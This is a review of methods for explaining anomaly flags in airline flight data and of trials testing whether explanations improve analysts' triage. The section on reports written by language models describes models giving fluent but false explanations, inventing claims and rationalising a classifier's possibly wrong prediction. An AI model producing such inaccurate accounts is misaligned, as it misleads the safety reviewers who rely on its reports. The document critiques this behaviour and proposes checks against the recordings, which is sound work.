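The statement also helps the airline rate severity, because it points to the most credible accident. For lost separation, that is a collision, and for a fast, late approach, it is probably running off the runway. The statement helps analysts find trends too, because a count of overshoots is easier to interpret than a count of top-ranked parameters, and the airline could write an exceedance rule for overshoots.

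The Morning Report had plain-language descriptions in 2004, but they described statistics. Making software use an expert's concepts is harder. NASA researchers tried to do this by asking experts for their reasons.

### How NASA turned reasons into features

In *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, Sharma, Das and colleagues (2016) used radar tracks of the last 30 nautical miles of arrivals at Denver. They averaged each aircraft's latitude, longitude, altitude and distance from the nearest aircraft over every half mile. They added measurements of the turn onto final approach, such as its speed, angle and overshoot. They also recorded whether the nearest aircraft was using the same runway, using a parallel one or following the same flow of traffic.

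An existing detector, Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD), first flagged the unusual flights. The researchers then used active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person labels next. It works like this:

1. The program trains a classifier on two flagged flights, one that experts have labelled operationally significant and one that they have labelled not significant.
2. The classifier ranks the other flagged flights, and the program picks the one most likely to be significant.
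3. An expert labels that flight and gives a reason.
4. If the flight is significant, the researchers turn the reason into a new feature where they can, and calculate it for every flight, labelled or not.
5. The program retrains the classifier, giving the new feature extra weight, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget of labels.

For loss of separation, the experts' definition became a yes-or-no feature. It is "yes" when all of these conditions hold:

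- horizontal separation is less than 3 miles;
- vertical separation is less than 1,000 feet;
- the nearest aircraft is not on a parallel runway;
- the nearest aircraft is not part of the same flow.

None of these conditions is alarming by itself. A classifier might eventually learn the combination from the original measurements, but it would need examples of significant flights, which are scarce. The expert can supply the whole rule after seeing one flight.

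Two other reasons covered most of the remaining significant flights. One was a large overshoot, which the researchers turned into a threshold they could set by hand or from the flights labelled so far. The other, "unusual flight path", was too vague for a rule, so they averaged the tracks of all the flights landing on each runway and measured how far a flight strayed from that average over the last ten points, or about five miles. This turned the expert's phrase back into a statistical comparison, so a reviewer learns less from a flag based on it than from one based on "lost separation".

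The experts' notes on harmless flights, such as "speed not a factor", did not become features. Sharma and colleagues found that people can usually explain why a flight is anomalous but often not why a flight isn't. This limits the method's use in triage, because most reviews end in dismissal and the method gives no reason for dismissing a flight.

Each new feature had 100 times the weight of an original one. With 16 original features and three new ones, the experts' reasons made up 300 of 316 units of weight, or about 95 per cent. The classifier still outputs a ranking rather than an explanation in words, but a display could easily show which of the three reasons applied to each flight. That explanation would be largely faithful, since the reasons would account for most of the ranking.

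### What the Denver tests found

The main test used about 2,400 arrivals from August 2014, of which MKAD flagged 153. Two experts reviewed the flagged flights independently and resolved their disagreements by reading each other's labels and reasons. They judged 26 of the flights operationally significant. The review took about 33 hours, or 13 minutes per flight, spread over several weeks.

The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on half of the flagged flights and tested it on the other half. They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked flights that were significant. When experts labelled flights in order of anomaly score and gave no reasons, precision reached 0.57 in the top five and 0.61 in the top ten. When the program picked the flights most likely to be significant for experts to label, and used the experts' reasons, precision reached 1.0 in the top five and 0.76 in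 the top ten.

The table shows how many labelled flights each method needed to reach a given precision. The researchers stopped at 45.

| Order of labelling | 0.7 in top five | 0.8 in top five | 0.75 in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| By anomaly score | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Likeliest first, no reasons | 16 | 32 | 34 |
| Likeliest first, with reasons | 2 | 8 | 29 |

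The reasons helped most at the very top of the list and when there were few labels. In the top ten, the program did nearly as well without them, so most of that gain came from choosing the flights well. The result of 1.0 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the weight of 100 after comparing four weights on the same flights. They had too few flights to set some aside for that choice.

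Sharma and colleagues also tested the trained classifier on data from two other months at Denver. They report its gains over MKAD as percentages, and the precision figures in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| | July 2014 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 149 | 257 |
| Operationally significant | 24 (16%) | 84 (33%) |
| MKAD, top five and top ten | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Classifier, top five | 0.46 | 0.30 |
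| Classifier, top ten | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The classifier's gain of 110 per cent in the top ten for July 2015 is large partly because MKAD did very badly that month. The classifier's top five was no better than a random pick from the 257 labelled flights, which would have been right about a third of the time. The researchers think MKAD did badly because landing procedures and other rules had changed, and that the classifier still worked because the nature of significant events had not. The classifier outperformed MKAD, but the July 2015 figures only weakly support their claim that it can run on new data without further labelling.

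An airline has other grounds for caution about these results. Radar tracks contain no flap positions, engine settings or control inputs, and the researchers intended the ranking for air traffic controllers. An airline's own recordings show little about other traffic, so its experts would need different reasons, such as late flaps or a late flare. The method should work with those reasons, but the Denver tests did not include them.

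Sharma and colleagues inferred that review time could fall to less than a third, because precision levelled off after about 35 labels. At 13 minutes each, 35 flights would take under eight hours. But the experts had already labelled all 153 flights, and the program only revealed the labels as it requested them. In slides for a tool called *ASK-the-Expert*, Das (2017) claims a reduction of up to 75 per cent in review time. The original study gives the same percentage for the drop from 32 labels to 8, but that figure counts flights and excludes the work of turning reasons into features.

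Finally, 17 per cent of the flags in the main test were significant, but the same study gives the usual figure as under 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, 153 flags would include one or two significant flights. The program needs one to start, and even a perfect ranking could put no more than two in the top five. Either MKAD's flags at Denver were unusually good or these experts had a broad idea of what was significant.

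### A tool for asking the expert

At Denver, the experts typed their labels and reasons into a spreadsheet. In *ASK-the-Expert*, Das, Avrekh and colleagues describe a program to replace that spreadsheet. They point out that the main benefit of active learning is less reviewing, which a simulation with labels collected beforehand cannot deliver.

The expert sees a list of flights in order of importance, with the most anomalous features of each. Opening a flight brings up plots of single features and of features that interact, and a map of its path among other flights that landed on the same runway. The expert then labels the flight and notes the reason. A second program collects the answers and settles disagreements between experts by majority vote or by passing them to an investigator. It also builds new features by joining existing ones with "and" or "or", and sends everything back for retraining.

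The tool combines a comparison with normal flights, something close to an attribution, and an operational reason. The map matters because a flight is harder to label than a photograph, which usually contains everything the labeller needs. However, experts who see the most anomalous features before giving a reason may repeat those features as their reason. Das and colleagues describe a demonstration of the tool but report no measured review times.

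### Asking about the flights that would teach the model most

In *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues later used active learning on an airline's recorder data. Their method, SALAD, classifies approaches as nominal or as one of three anomalies: deviation from the target landing speed, deviation from the glide slope, or late flaps. A reviewer would recognise all three, although experts give SALAD only the category, not a reason.

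The Denver program asked about the flights most likely to be significant. SALAD looks for the flights whose labels would improve the model most. The researchers compared four ways of choosing them:

- Random choice.
- Entropy, which picks flights for which the model spreads its probability most evenly across the categories.
- BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which runs the model several times with parts of it randomly switched off and picks flights on which the runs confidently disagree.
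- Clustering, which sorts the flights into one more group than there are categories. The extra group collects flights that the model can't place, and the program asks mainly about those at first and about all groups more evenly later.

With 200 labels, less than 1 per cent of the training data, the clustering method classified about 75 per cent of approaches correctly. With 600 labels, it classified more than 85 per cent correctly. For comparison, two-thirds of the 30,522 recordings were nominal, so if the accuracy counts every flight equally, a program that called every flight nominal would score 67 per cent. The labels existed before the experiment, as they did at Denver, so the expert review in each round was simulated.

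### Rules learned from flight paths

Instead of asking experts for rules, software can be used to learn rules that people can read. Temporal logic is a notation for requirements on values over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", each of which can apply to a stretch of time. Kong, Jones and Belta's *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* gives the example of a train that brakes within 500 metres of a platform at 50 kilometres per hour and must then stop within a certain range of times.

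Researchers at Purdue University applied this to arrivals at New York's LaGuardia airport. The project's page, *NASA Big Data Analytics*, describes a method that first groups flights with similar arrival patterns, then chooses the structure of a rule, and finally adjusts the numbers in the rule to fit the data. Under one rule, a normal flight stays in one area until three minutes before touchdown and in a second area from then on.

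The anomaly score is the flight's distance from the edge of the rule, positive inside and negative outside. On one flight, the scores for position, height and speed were all positive until the aircraft dropped below the learned lower limit for height, 82 seconds before touchdown. The crew abandoned the landing 68 seconds later. A reviewer would learn which limit the flight crossed, when and by how much, as with an exceedance. Unlike an exceedance limit, this one is learned from past flights, so a common bad habit will count as normal.

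Deshmukh, Sun and Hwang (2019), in *Data-Driven Precursor Detection Algorithm for Terminal Airspace Operations*, went on to look for early signs of go-arounds, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Of 9,634 arrivals, 48 went around. The rule that identifies a go-around is easy to read. Over the last five of 60 time steps, a normal flight's altitude must stay below a line that falls from 440 to 330 (presumably feet). For the early sign, they tried several quantities and kept the one that predicted go-arounds best:

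f = (ḣ ÷ h) × (v² ÷ g)

Here h is altitude, ḣ is its rate of change, v is groundspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The rule requires f to stay below 37 throughout the first 55 time steps. It caught 35 of the 48 go-arounds with five false alarms, which gives a precision of 87.5 per cent and a recall (the share of go-arounds caught) of 72.9 per cent. The average warning time was seven seconds.

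This rule is short and readable, but no pilot would explain a flight that way, so someone still has to put it into operational terms. Its meaning also depends on whether climb or descent counts as positive. As printed, f is positive only when altitude is increasing, so a value above 37 might mark the start of the go-around. If the researchers counted descent as positive, it would mark an aircraft that was low, fast and descending quickly, which is a good reason to go around.

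Deshmukh and colleagues also tried a neural network. It caught 41 of the 48 go-arounds with the same number of false alarms and gave 11 seconds' warning, but they acknowledge that such models can't always be interpreted or written down concisely. Part of the network's advantage over the rule may come from an extra input, the distance to the preceding aircraft, rather than from its less readable form. "Too close to the aircraft ahead" is something any pilot would say, and a simple rule about that distance might have closed part of the gap.

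### Normal flight A, but for change B

Der, Yeh and colleagues noticed in *PUPAE* (2024) that specialists in many fields already use counterfactual explanations, which describe an oddity as like a normal case except for one change. A flagged flight would be explained as "like normal flight A, but for change B".

PUPAE starts with a flagged recording and its closest match among normal recordings. It tries eight kinds of change, such as stretching the recording in time, ignoring a short section, smoothing out noise or moving part of the recording up or down. It measures how much closer each change brings the two recordings, with adjustments so that a change can't score well by ignoring most of the data. It then reports the change that works best.

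The same idea can explain a fast approach. The table gives made-up speeds in knots above the target landing speed.

| Miles to touchdown | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagged flight | 41 | 40 | 39 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| Flight A, slowing two miles later | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The distance between the two flights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is 34.1. Suppose the system flags any flight more than 10 away from its nearest normal flight.

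One possible difference from flight A is a constant excess of speed. The best single correction, taking 12 knots off the flagged flight at every point, reduces the distance to 17.3, so the system would still flag it. Another possible difference is that the crew slowed down later. Assuming that flight A was also 40 knots above target before the six-mile point, allowing for a one-mile delay leaves a distance of 18.4, while allowing for two miles leaves only 2.0. The explanation is therefore "like flight A, but the crew slowed down two miles later".

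This is much more useful than "speed contributed 100 per cent" because it gives the reviewer a distance, a normal flight for comparison and a question for the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper might learn that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up. The explanation does not include that reason, and the words "the crew" suggest that slowing down late was the crew's decision. "The aircraft slowed down two miles later" would be safer.

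An airline would also have to change how PUPAE measures distance. In its main example, Der and colleagues rescale each recording to the same average and spread so that they can compare shapes. After this rescaling, an approach flown a constant 15 knots faster than flight A would look identical to flight A.

The researchers tested PUPAE by inserting artificial anomalies into 9,600 recordings from people, machines and electricity use, none of them from aircraft. A detector found 7,831 of the anomalies, and PUPAE identified the right kind of change for 84.4 per cent of those. Its accuracy varied widely with the kind of change. It was right every time for sections reversed in time, which are unlikely to occur on a flight. It was right 57 per cent of the time for sudden changes of level, as when a sensor develops an offset, and only 44 per cent of the time for changes in timing, the closest match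 to a late deceleration.

PUPAE also allows only one change per explanation. Der and colleagues found that multiple causes are rare in standard test data, but a bad approach can have several, like the coastal A320 flight with five exceedances. A counterfactual that changes only the speed may also describe a flight that no aircraft could have flown, because a different speed would have required different thrust, flaps or height.

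### Reports written by language models

Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) includes generative AI among the technologies creating new opportunities for safety management. A language model can turn features, rules and comparisons into a paragraph that a busy safety manager will read, but the paragraph can be just as fluent when it is false.

FlightLLM, the system that Xu and colleagues built, explains hard landings. They tested it on 704 Airbus A320 flights, counting a landing as hard if vertical acceleration reached 1.5g. The language model does not receive the recording itself, because such models handle long series of numbers poorly. Instead, the software prepares four kinds of material from the 30 seconds before touchdown:

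- Features calculated from the recording. Some are statistical, and others have a physical meaning, such as the descent rate from 20 feet to touchdown.
- A translation of those features into words such as "high" or "low", based on where each value falls among the flights in the data.
- A prediction by CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning model, of whether the landing was hard.
- The most similar normal and hard landings, for contrast.

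Xu and colleagues combine this with aviation knowledge in a prompt for a classification and an explanation. They report competitive accuracy and describe the explanations as direct and reasonable.

Each step makes the text easier to write but less trustworthy. A label such as "high" depends on the comparison group and omits the feet and seconds that a reviewer needs. The language model receives the CatBoost prediction before it writes, so it may produce a convincing explanation for a wrong conclusion. The system is designed to look for causes in how the pilots handled the aircraft, so it could easily describe a gust as a mistake. The prompt is meant to prevent invented claims, but none of the system's five modules checks the finished explanation against the traces.

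Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these errors in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, using simulated engine faults in a Cessna 172. Their language model receives a classifier's most likely faults, the sensors with abnormal readings, and a written chain of cause and effect for each fault. For example, hotter oil becomes thinner, which lowers the oil pressure. The model's report must compare the sensor evidence with the chain and explain why it rules out other faults.

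Supplying the chains raised the reports' coverage of the causal steps from 0.343 to 0.706 and reduced the rate of invented claims by 19.7 per cent. Even when given the right chain, the model left out a good part of it, and if the reduction is relative, about four-fifths of the invented claims remained. The test also favoured the system. The chains came from the simulator that produced the faults, so they were bound to match the data, whereas a real engine may fail in a way that nobody has documented.

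For aviation more widely, *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites studies in which specialised language models gave false information in 15 to 25 per cent of answers to technical questions, including references to regulations that do not exist. The figure is second-hand and concerns questions about documents, not flight data, and newer models may do better. The figure still supports the paper's conclusion that such models need a separate means of verification.

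Much of that verification could be automated for flight data. An airline could require the language model to state a parameter, a time and a value for each claim, and have ordinary software check them against the recording. Readable temporal-logic rules would suit this well, because a computer can run them on the recording.

| Sentence in the report | Check against the recording |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was 18 knots above its target speed at 1,000 feet | Subtract the target speed from the recorded speed at that height |
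| The speed stayed more than 10 knots high until touchdown | Test whether this was always true from 1,000 feet down |
| The flaps reached their landing setting below 500 feet | Compare the height at which the setting was reached |
| The crew set the flaps late because they were distracted | The recording cannot confirm this |

The software would delete any sentence that failed and mark the last one as a guess. This would catch false statements but not omissions. A report could accurately describe a drift off the centreline but leave out the wind shift, so the reviewer would still need the traces. *AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) describes a security tool for military aircraft that similarly separates the two levels. The pilot receives a plain statement of what is under attack, and a more technical explanation lists the features behind the alert.

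### Whether known categories hide new hazards

If every flag must arrive as a statement that experts already use, the system may miss new hazards, just as exceedance rules do.

Sharma and colleagues set out to find, among other things, high and fast arrivals that could become unstable approaches. But the Denver classifier's "unusual flight path" feature, for example, uses only latitude and longitude. A high, fast aircraft that follows the normal ground track, turns without overshooting and stays clear of traffic therefore meets none of the three expert reasons, which carry 95 per cent of the weight. MKAD might flag it, but the classifier would probably then move it down the list.

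The researchers accept that their reasons are far from complete and expect experts to keep adding more. Their planned drop-down menu of reasons could hinder this, because if it is built from existing features, it will have no entry for something nobody has measured. They also suggest training the classifier on flights with the lowest anomaly scores, labelled "not significant" without review. The classifier would then learn to ignore hazards that are common enough to look normal, such as easyJet's high descent rates.

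SALAD offers a partial answer. In one experiment, Memarzadeh and colleagues started the model with only five nominal flights and five speed anomalies, leaving out the glide-slope and late-flap categories. The model requested ten labels per round and added each hidden category as soon as a label revealed it. To classify at least 60 per cent of each kind of anomaly correctly, it needed 130 to 180 labels when BALD or clustering selected the flights, and up to 460 when they were selected at random.

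So a system with categories can discover new ones if some of the questions it sends to experts are about flights it can't classify. But the hidden categories were not very rare. Even the smaller one, late flaps, had almost a thousand recordings, whereas Oehling and Barry's model had only three full-circle approaches to find. The simulated experts also recognised every hidden anomaly at once, because someone had already defined it. An expert who sees a new hazard may have no name for it and label the flight harmless.

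The categories can help analysts find unfamiliar flights if analysts use them to remove known problems first. A NASA team describes removing known problems from the list of anomalies and then examining the rest in ALPA's *Extending the Wingspan of Data* (2024), an article in the American pilots' union magazine. But the team also describes a trained classifier that decides whether an anomaly is a real issue or a false alarm. Although human experts make the final assessment, they may never see the anomalies the classifier has dismissed.

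An airline could reduce that risk by making "unexplained" a separate category and reserving part of the reviewers' time for it. If reviewers can handle 20 flags a week, they might set aside five for flights with high anomaly scores that fit no known description. Those flags would come without a statement, so the reviewer would need the comparison plots and an attribution instead. Most would probably be harmless, but a pattern like the full-circle approaches would appear in this category before anyone had a name for it.

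## Whether explanations improve triage decisions

Comparison plots, attributions and expert statements are all meant to improve triage. An explanation improves triage if reviewers catch more of the operationally significant flights, escalate fewer harmless ones, or work faster at the same accuracy. It can easily help with one of these and hurt another, so a study that measures only one can mislead.

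### When the measures disagree

The Denver review covered 153 flags, 26 of them significant, and took 13 minutes per flag. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose an explanation cuts the review to 8 minutes a flight, but reviewers miss four more significant flights.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 33.2 hours | 20.4 hours |
| Significant flights caught, of 26 | 24 (92%) | 20 (77%) |
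| Harmless flights escalated, of 127 | 15 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, of 153 | 136 (88.9%) | 137 (89.5%) |
| Significant flights caught per hour | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Accuracy rises slightly, and reviewers catch 35 per cent more significant flights per hour. Neither figure shows that the number of significant flights they dismiss has tripled, from two to six.

The airline could use the 12.75 hours it saved to review another 95 flags. If at least 5 or 6 per cent of those were significant, reviewers would find enough to offset the four they missed, though these would be different flights. If the airline simply cut the reviewers' hours, it would miss one more significant flight for every three hours saved.

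The result also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If missing a significant flight is k times as bad as escalating a harmless one, the weighted total of errors is 2k + 15 without the explanation and 6k + 10 with it. The explanation therefore makes triage worse whenever k is above 1.25, and most airlines would probably set k much higher.

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* that a reviewer's misses add to the model's. If the model flags 60 per cent of significant flights, the airline in this example catches 55 per cent of all significant flights without the explanation and 46 per cent with it.

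To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare reviewers who see the data and the score with reviewers who also see the explanation. A third group that sees only the data shows how much the score contributes. Researchers often leave out the group that sees the score without the explanation. In a 2018 study, for example, anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model's score and SHAP explanations than with neither, so the score alone might have produced the whole gain.

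### The search for a trial with flight data analysts

Three searches of arXiv, a preprint server, found no controlled study in which flight data analysts judged flags with and without explanations. The searches did not cover aviation journals or airlines' internal work, so one may exist.

Published expert reviews have not tested whether explanations improve triage decisions. The pilots in Oehling and Barry's study and the experts in the Malta study showed how many flags were worth an expert's time, but nobody gave a second group of reviewers the same flights with a different explanation. Li came closest by varying the display between reviews, but measured only the pilots' satisfaction. NASA's review-time estimates for Denver came from a simulation.

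More recent work also leaves open whether explanations improve triage decisions. Xu and colleagues support their written explanations of hard landings with a case study. *GURU* (2026) describes a tool that sorts unusual air traffic into four categories, including data quality and safety-relevant, and shows the evidence for each choice, but it leaves evaluation under realistic operating conditions for later. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) compares a monitor's alerts with expert judgement on real traffic, which tests whether the alerts are right but not whether explanations help the people who receive them.

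If an expert calls an explanation reasonable, that shows the explanation is plausible, but not that it changed the expert's decision. Testing for a change requires a comparison with what similar experts decide without the explanation.

### What explanations did for fraud analysts

The cleanest evidence comes from online payments. A model scores each payment for fraud risk, software accepts the safest payments and rejects the riskiest, and analysts decide most of those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments from this middle band.

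The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details and the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a more realistic version of the study with the same three analysts. Fraudulent payments made up 15 per cent of the total, the real rate, instead of half as in the first study. The analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, and each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. In two placebo conditions, the analysts saw "explanations" made of random features,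 or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: fraud caught | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 46 | 82% | 38% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43 | 81% | 41% | 66 |
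| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 50 | 83% | 39% | 58 |
| With random features | – | – | – | 83% | 39% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | – | 81% | 30% | 62 |

In 2021 the score lowered analysts' accuracy to about 50%. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the difference from the score alone could have been due to chance. In 2022 the score raised accuracy, and adding explanations didn't raise it further. Showing analysts random features worked about as well as showing them real explanations, although they said they were more confident in their decisions with the real ones.

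In 2022 the analysts caught 49 per cent of the fraud with the score alone, but only 38 to 41 per cent with a real explanation. This drop is more worrying than the accuracy results, which do not show it. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, each condition included about 75 frauds, so the difference is seven or eight frauds, which could be due to chance. The study did not show that explanations harm detection, but it was too small to rule out a fairly serious loss.

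Amarasinghe and colleagues also weighed each error by its cost to the shop. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' errors would lose. With the values they chose, it is:

regret = (0.8 × value of good payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds accepted) ÷ (4 × value of all good payments)

Accepting a fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as rejecting a good payment of the same value. Regret was 8.9 per cent with the score alone and 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with real explanations, but again the difference could be due to chance. If errors in the invented flight example were weighted by the same ratio, their total would rise from 22.5 to 32.5, even though accuracy improved.

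Explanations also slowed the analysts down in 2022, by 6 to 16 seconds compared with the score alone. These times include ten minutes for every payment an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Without that allowance, the times were roughly 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score, and 42 to 49 with real explanations. The score saved time mostly because analysts passed on fewer payments.

These results are tentative because only three analysts took part, and each went through the conditions in the same order. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Unlike at work, they also got no feedback on their decisions. In interviews, they said explanations could point them to useful data, but they wanted to know how accurate earlier explanations had been. One suggested putting the important information on a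 single screen to save scrolling.

### A larger test with students

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had far more participants, but they were students rather than professional alert reviewers. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered once after seeing five facts about the person and the model's score, and again after seeing a SHAP explanation.

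Accuracy was 59 per cent before the explanation and 61 per cent after it. A further test showed that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. The students reported about the same mental effort with and without SHAP.

The second experiment used 13 facts about each case and 57 participants, mostly graduate students. It also found no significant effect on accuracy, but SHAP could have done anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The data did not allow any conclusion about time.

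SHAP did change what participants considered. When they explained their judgement of one pupil's expected exam result, 11 out of 29 participants with SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 out of 20 without it. So an attribution can draw attention to something people would otherwise overlook, although in this experiment the extra attention did not measurably improve their answers.

### Trials with security analysts

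*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a much larger trial, with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails.

- The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no help from the software.
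- A second group of 59 saw the emails that the software judged malicious first, but did not know that software had chosen the order.
- A third group of 56 saw the same order, the software's verdict on each email and a brief rationale.

To see how analysts handled mistakes, Bono planted two wrong verdicts, one of each kind, in each set of 25 emails and made up rationales to support them. The table shows how often analysts classified each kind of email correctly.

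| Email and software's verdict | Number in each set | Control group | Group with verdicts and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, judged malicious | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, judged harmless | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, judged malicious | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, judged harmless | 1 | 83% | 54% |

Combined in these proportions, the results give an accuracy of about 68 per cent for the control group and 83 per cent for the group shown verdicts and rationales. Nearly all the gain came from recognising harmless emails, as both groups caught just over 80 per cent of the malicious ones. On malicious emails, analysts with the software's help did slightly better than the control group when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong.

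Analysts with the software found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute in the trial, assuming that they skip every email the software labels harmless. Bono compared the second and third groups and attributes 13 to 22 per cent of the gain to verdicts and rationales together, and the rest to the shorter queue. No analyst saw a verdict without a rationale, so the rationale's own contribution is unknown.

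*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports the most favorable result for explanations among people who do this kind of work. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 |
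| Counterfactual explanation | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 |

All participants had help from the software, but showing only the confidence bar is close to showing a bare score. An optional rationale alongside the bar raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and added less than a second to the time participants took. Counterfactuals also worked well, although participants found them the most tiring.

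If this result holds up, it strongly supports layered explanations. But with four alerts per display, each person could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Such coarse scores should vary widely by chance, so the reported significance (p below 0.001) is surprisingly strong. The accuracy figures also combine analysts with students, and Rajhans, who works for a security company, calls for larger studies in real workplaces.

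A tool that suggests which data to examine may help more than one that explains a score. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested such a tool with 13 people who were not security experts. For each intrusion alert, the tool suggested the most relevant kinds of data, such as packet counts, and showed evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent, and average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. A version that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds did not improve accuracy.

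Reports from everyday use are weaker evidence. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three full-time analysts received written explanations with alerts about possible money laundering. The share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61 to over 89 per cent, and the analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort. But the detection system changed at the same time, and a better detector alone could have raised the share.

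Users' preferences are even weaker evidence that explanations improve triage decisions. In *PARs* (2023), 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work ranked six forms of explanation, and 24 chose a short rule as the most useful. They were asked to assume that every explanation was accurate, so the study could not show whether rules helped them notice a mistake.

### Testing explanations on a simulated analyst

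Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers test explanations on software instead. Siddiqui and colleagues did this with sequential feature explanations, which list an anomaly's features in order of importance. The analyst uncovers one feature at a time until there is enough evidence to recognise the anomaly. The number of features uncovered, called the minimum feature prefix, measures the quality of the explanation, and a smaller number is better.

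Their recommended way of ordering the features starts with f, the detector's estimate of how common a combination of values is. The next feature, eᵢ, is the one that makes the combination uncovered so far as rare as possible:

eᵢ = the feature j with the lowest f(values already uncovered, xⱼ)

A simpler method ranks each feature by how rare its value is on its own. The difference matters for the engine in the earlier attribution example, where fuel flow was two standard deviations above average and fan speed was one standard deviation below, although the two normally rise together. Suppose these are two of sixty measurements, and only rudder position, at 2.5 standard deviations, is further from average than fuel flow.

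Both methods show the rudder position first and the fuel flow second. The sequential method shows the fan speed third, because a speed that low is extremely rare when the fuel flow is that high. An analyst could spot the conflict after seeing three features. The simpler method would show the fan speed around twentieth, because roughly a third of ordinary fan speed readings are at least that far from average.

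The simulated analyst is a set of random forests, models that each combine many decision trees. The researchers trained one forest for each combination of features, using the correct label for every case. As each feature is uncovered, the forest trained on the features shown so far estimates the probability that the case is normal. The anomaly counts as recognised when this probability drops to a set threshold. The researchers averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

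On more than 10,000 test sets, the researchers' methods needed fewer features than a random order did. On network intrusion data with 41 features, the recommended method needed just over one on average. The sequential and simpler methods did almost equally well with the researchers' own detector. The sequential method did better when they replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, so a good ordering may be of little use if the detector is poor.

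Testing explanations on a simulated analyst is an easy way to reject bad feature orderings, but it is weak evidence that an explanation would help a person. The simulated analyst is a random forest trained on correct labels, which flight reviewers rarely have. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired and can't be misled by a fluent but false explanation. The test also treats all features as equally easy to check, although a pilot can read a heading in seconds and may need to make a phone call to learn what a controller asked for.

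The measure also counts only true anomalies, so an explanation that made every harmless flight look dangerous would not lower the score. Because reviewers dismiss most flags, the measure leaves out most triage decisions.

Singh and colleagues tested suggested data on both simulated analysts and people. It improved the simulated analysts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.5 per cent on one dataset and 9 per cent on another, and raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points. The measures differ, and non-experts had plenty of room to improve, but the simulation did not predict the size of the human effect well.

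Some studies still use simulated reviewers. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tests its displays by simulation, and a study of 40 people is planned. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, assumes that analysts take a median of six minutes per case and refuse 3 per cent of legitimate payments. The paper acknowledges that the review time has no public source and that its staffing conclusions depend on these assumptions.

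### How far the results apply to flights

The extra time that explanations took in the fraud study would hardly matter in flight review. Sixteen seconds is a lot to add to a 51-second decision, but it is 2 per cent of a 13-minute review. An explanation could also save far more time on a flight, because Li's experts needed at least half an hour for each one, compared with the less than a minute that fraud analysts needed to read a payment.

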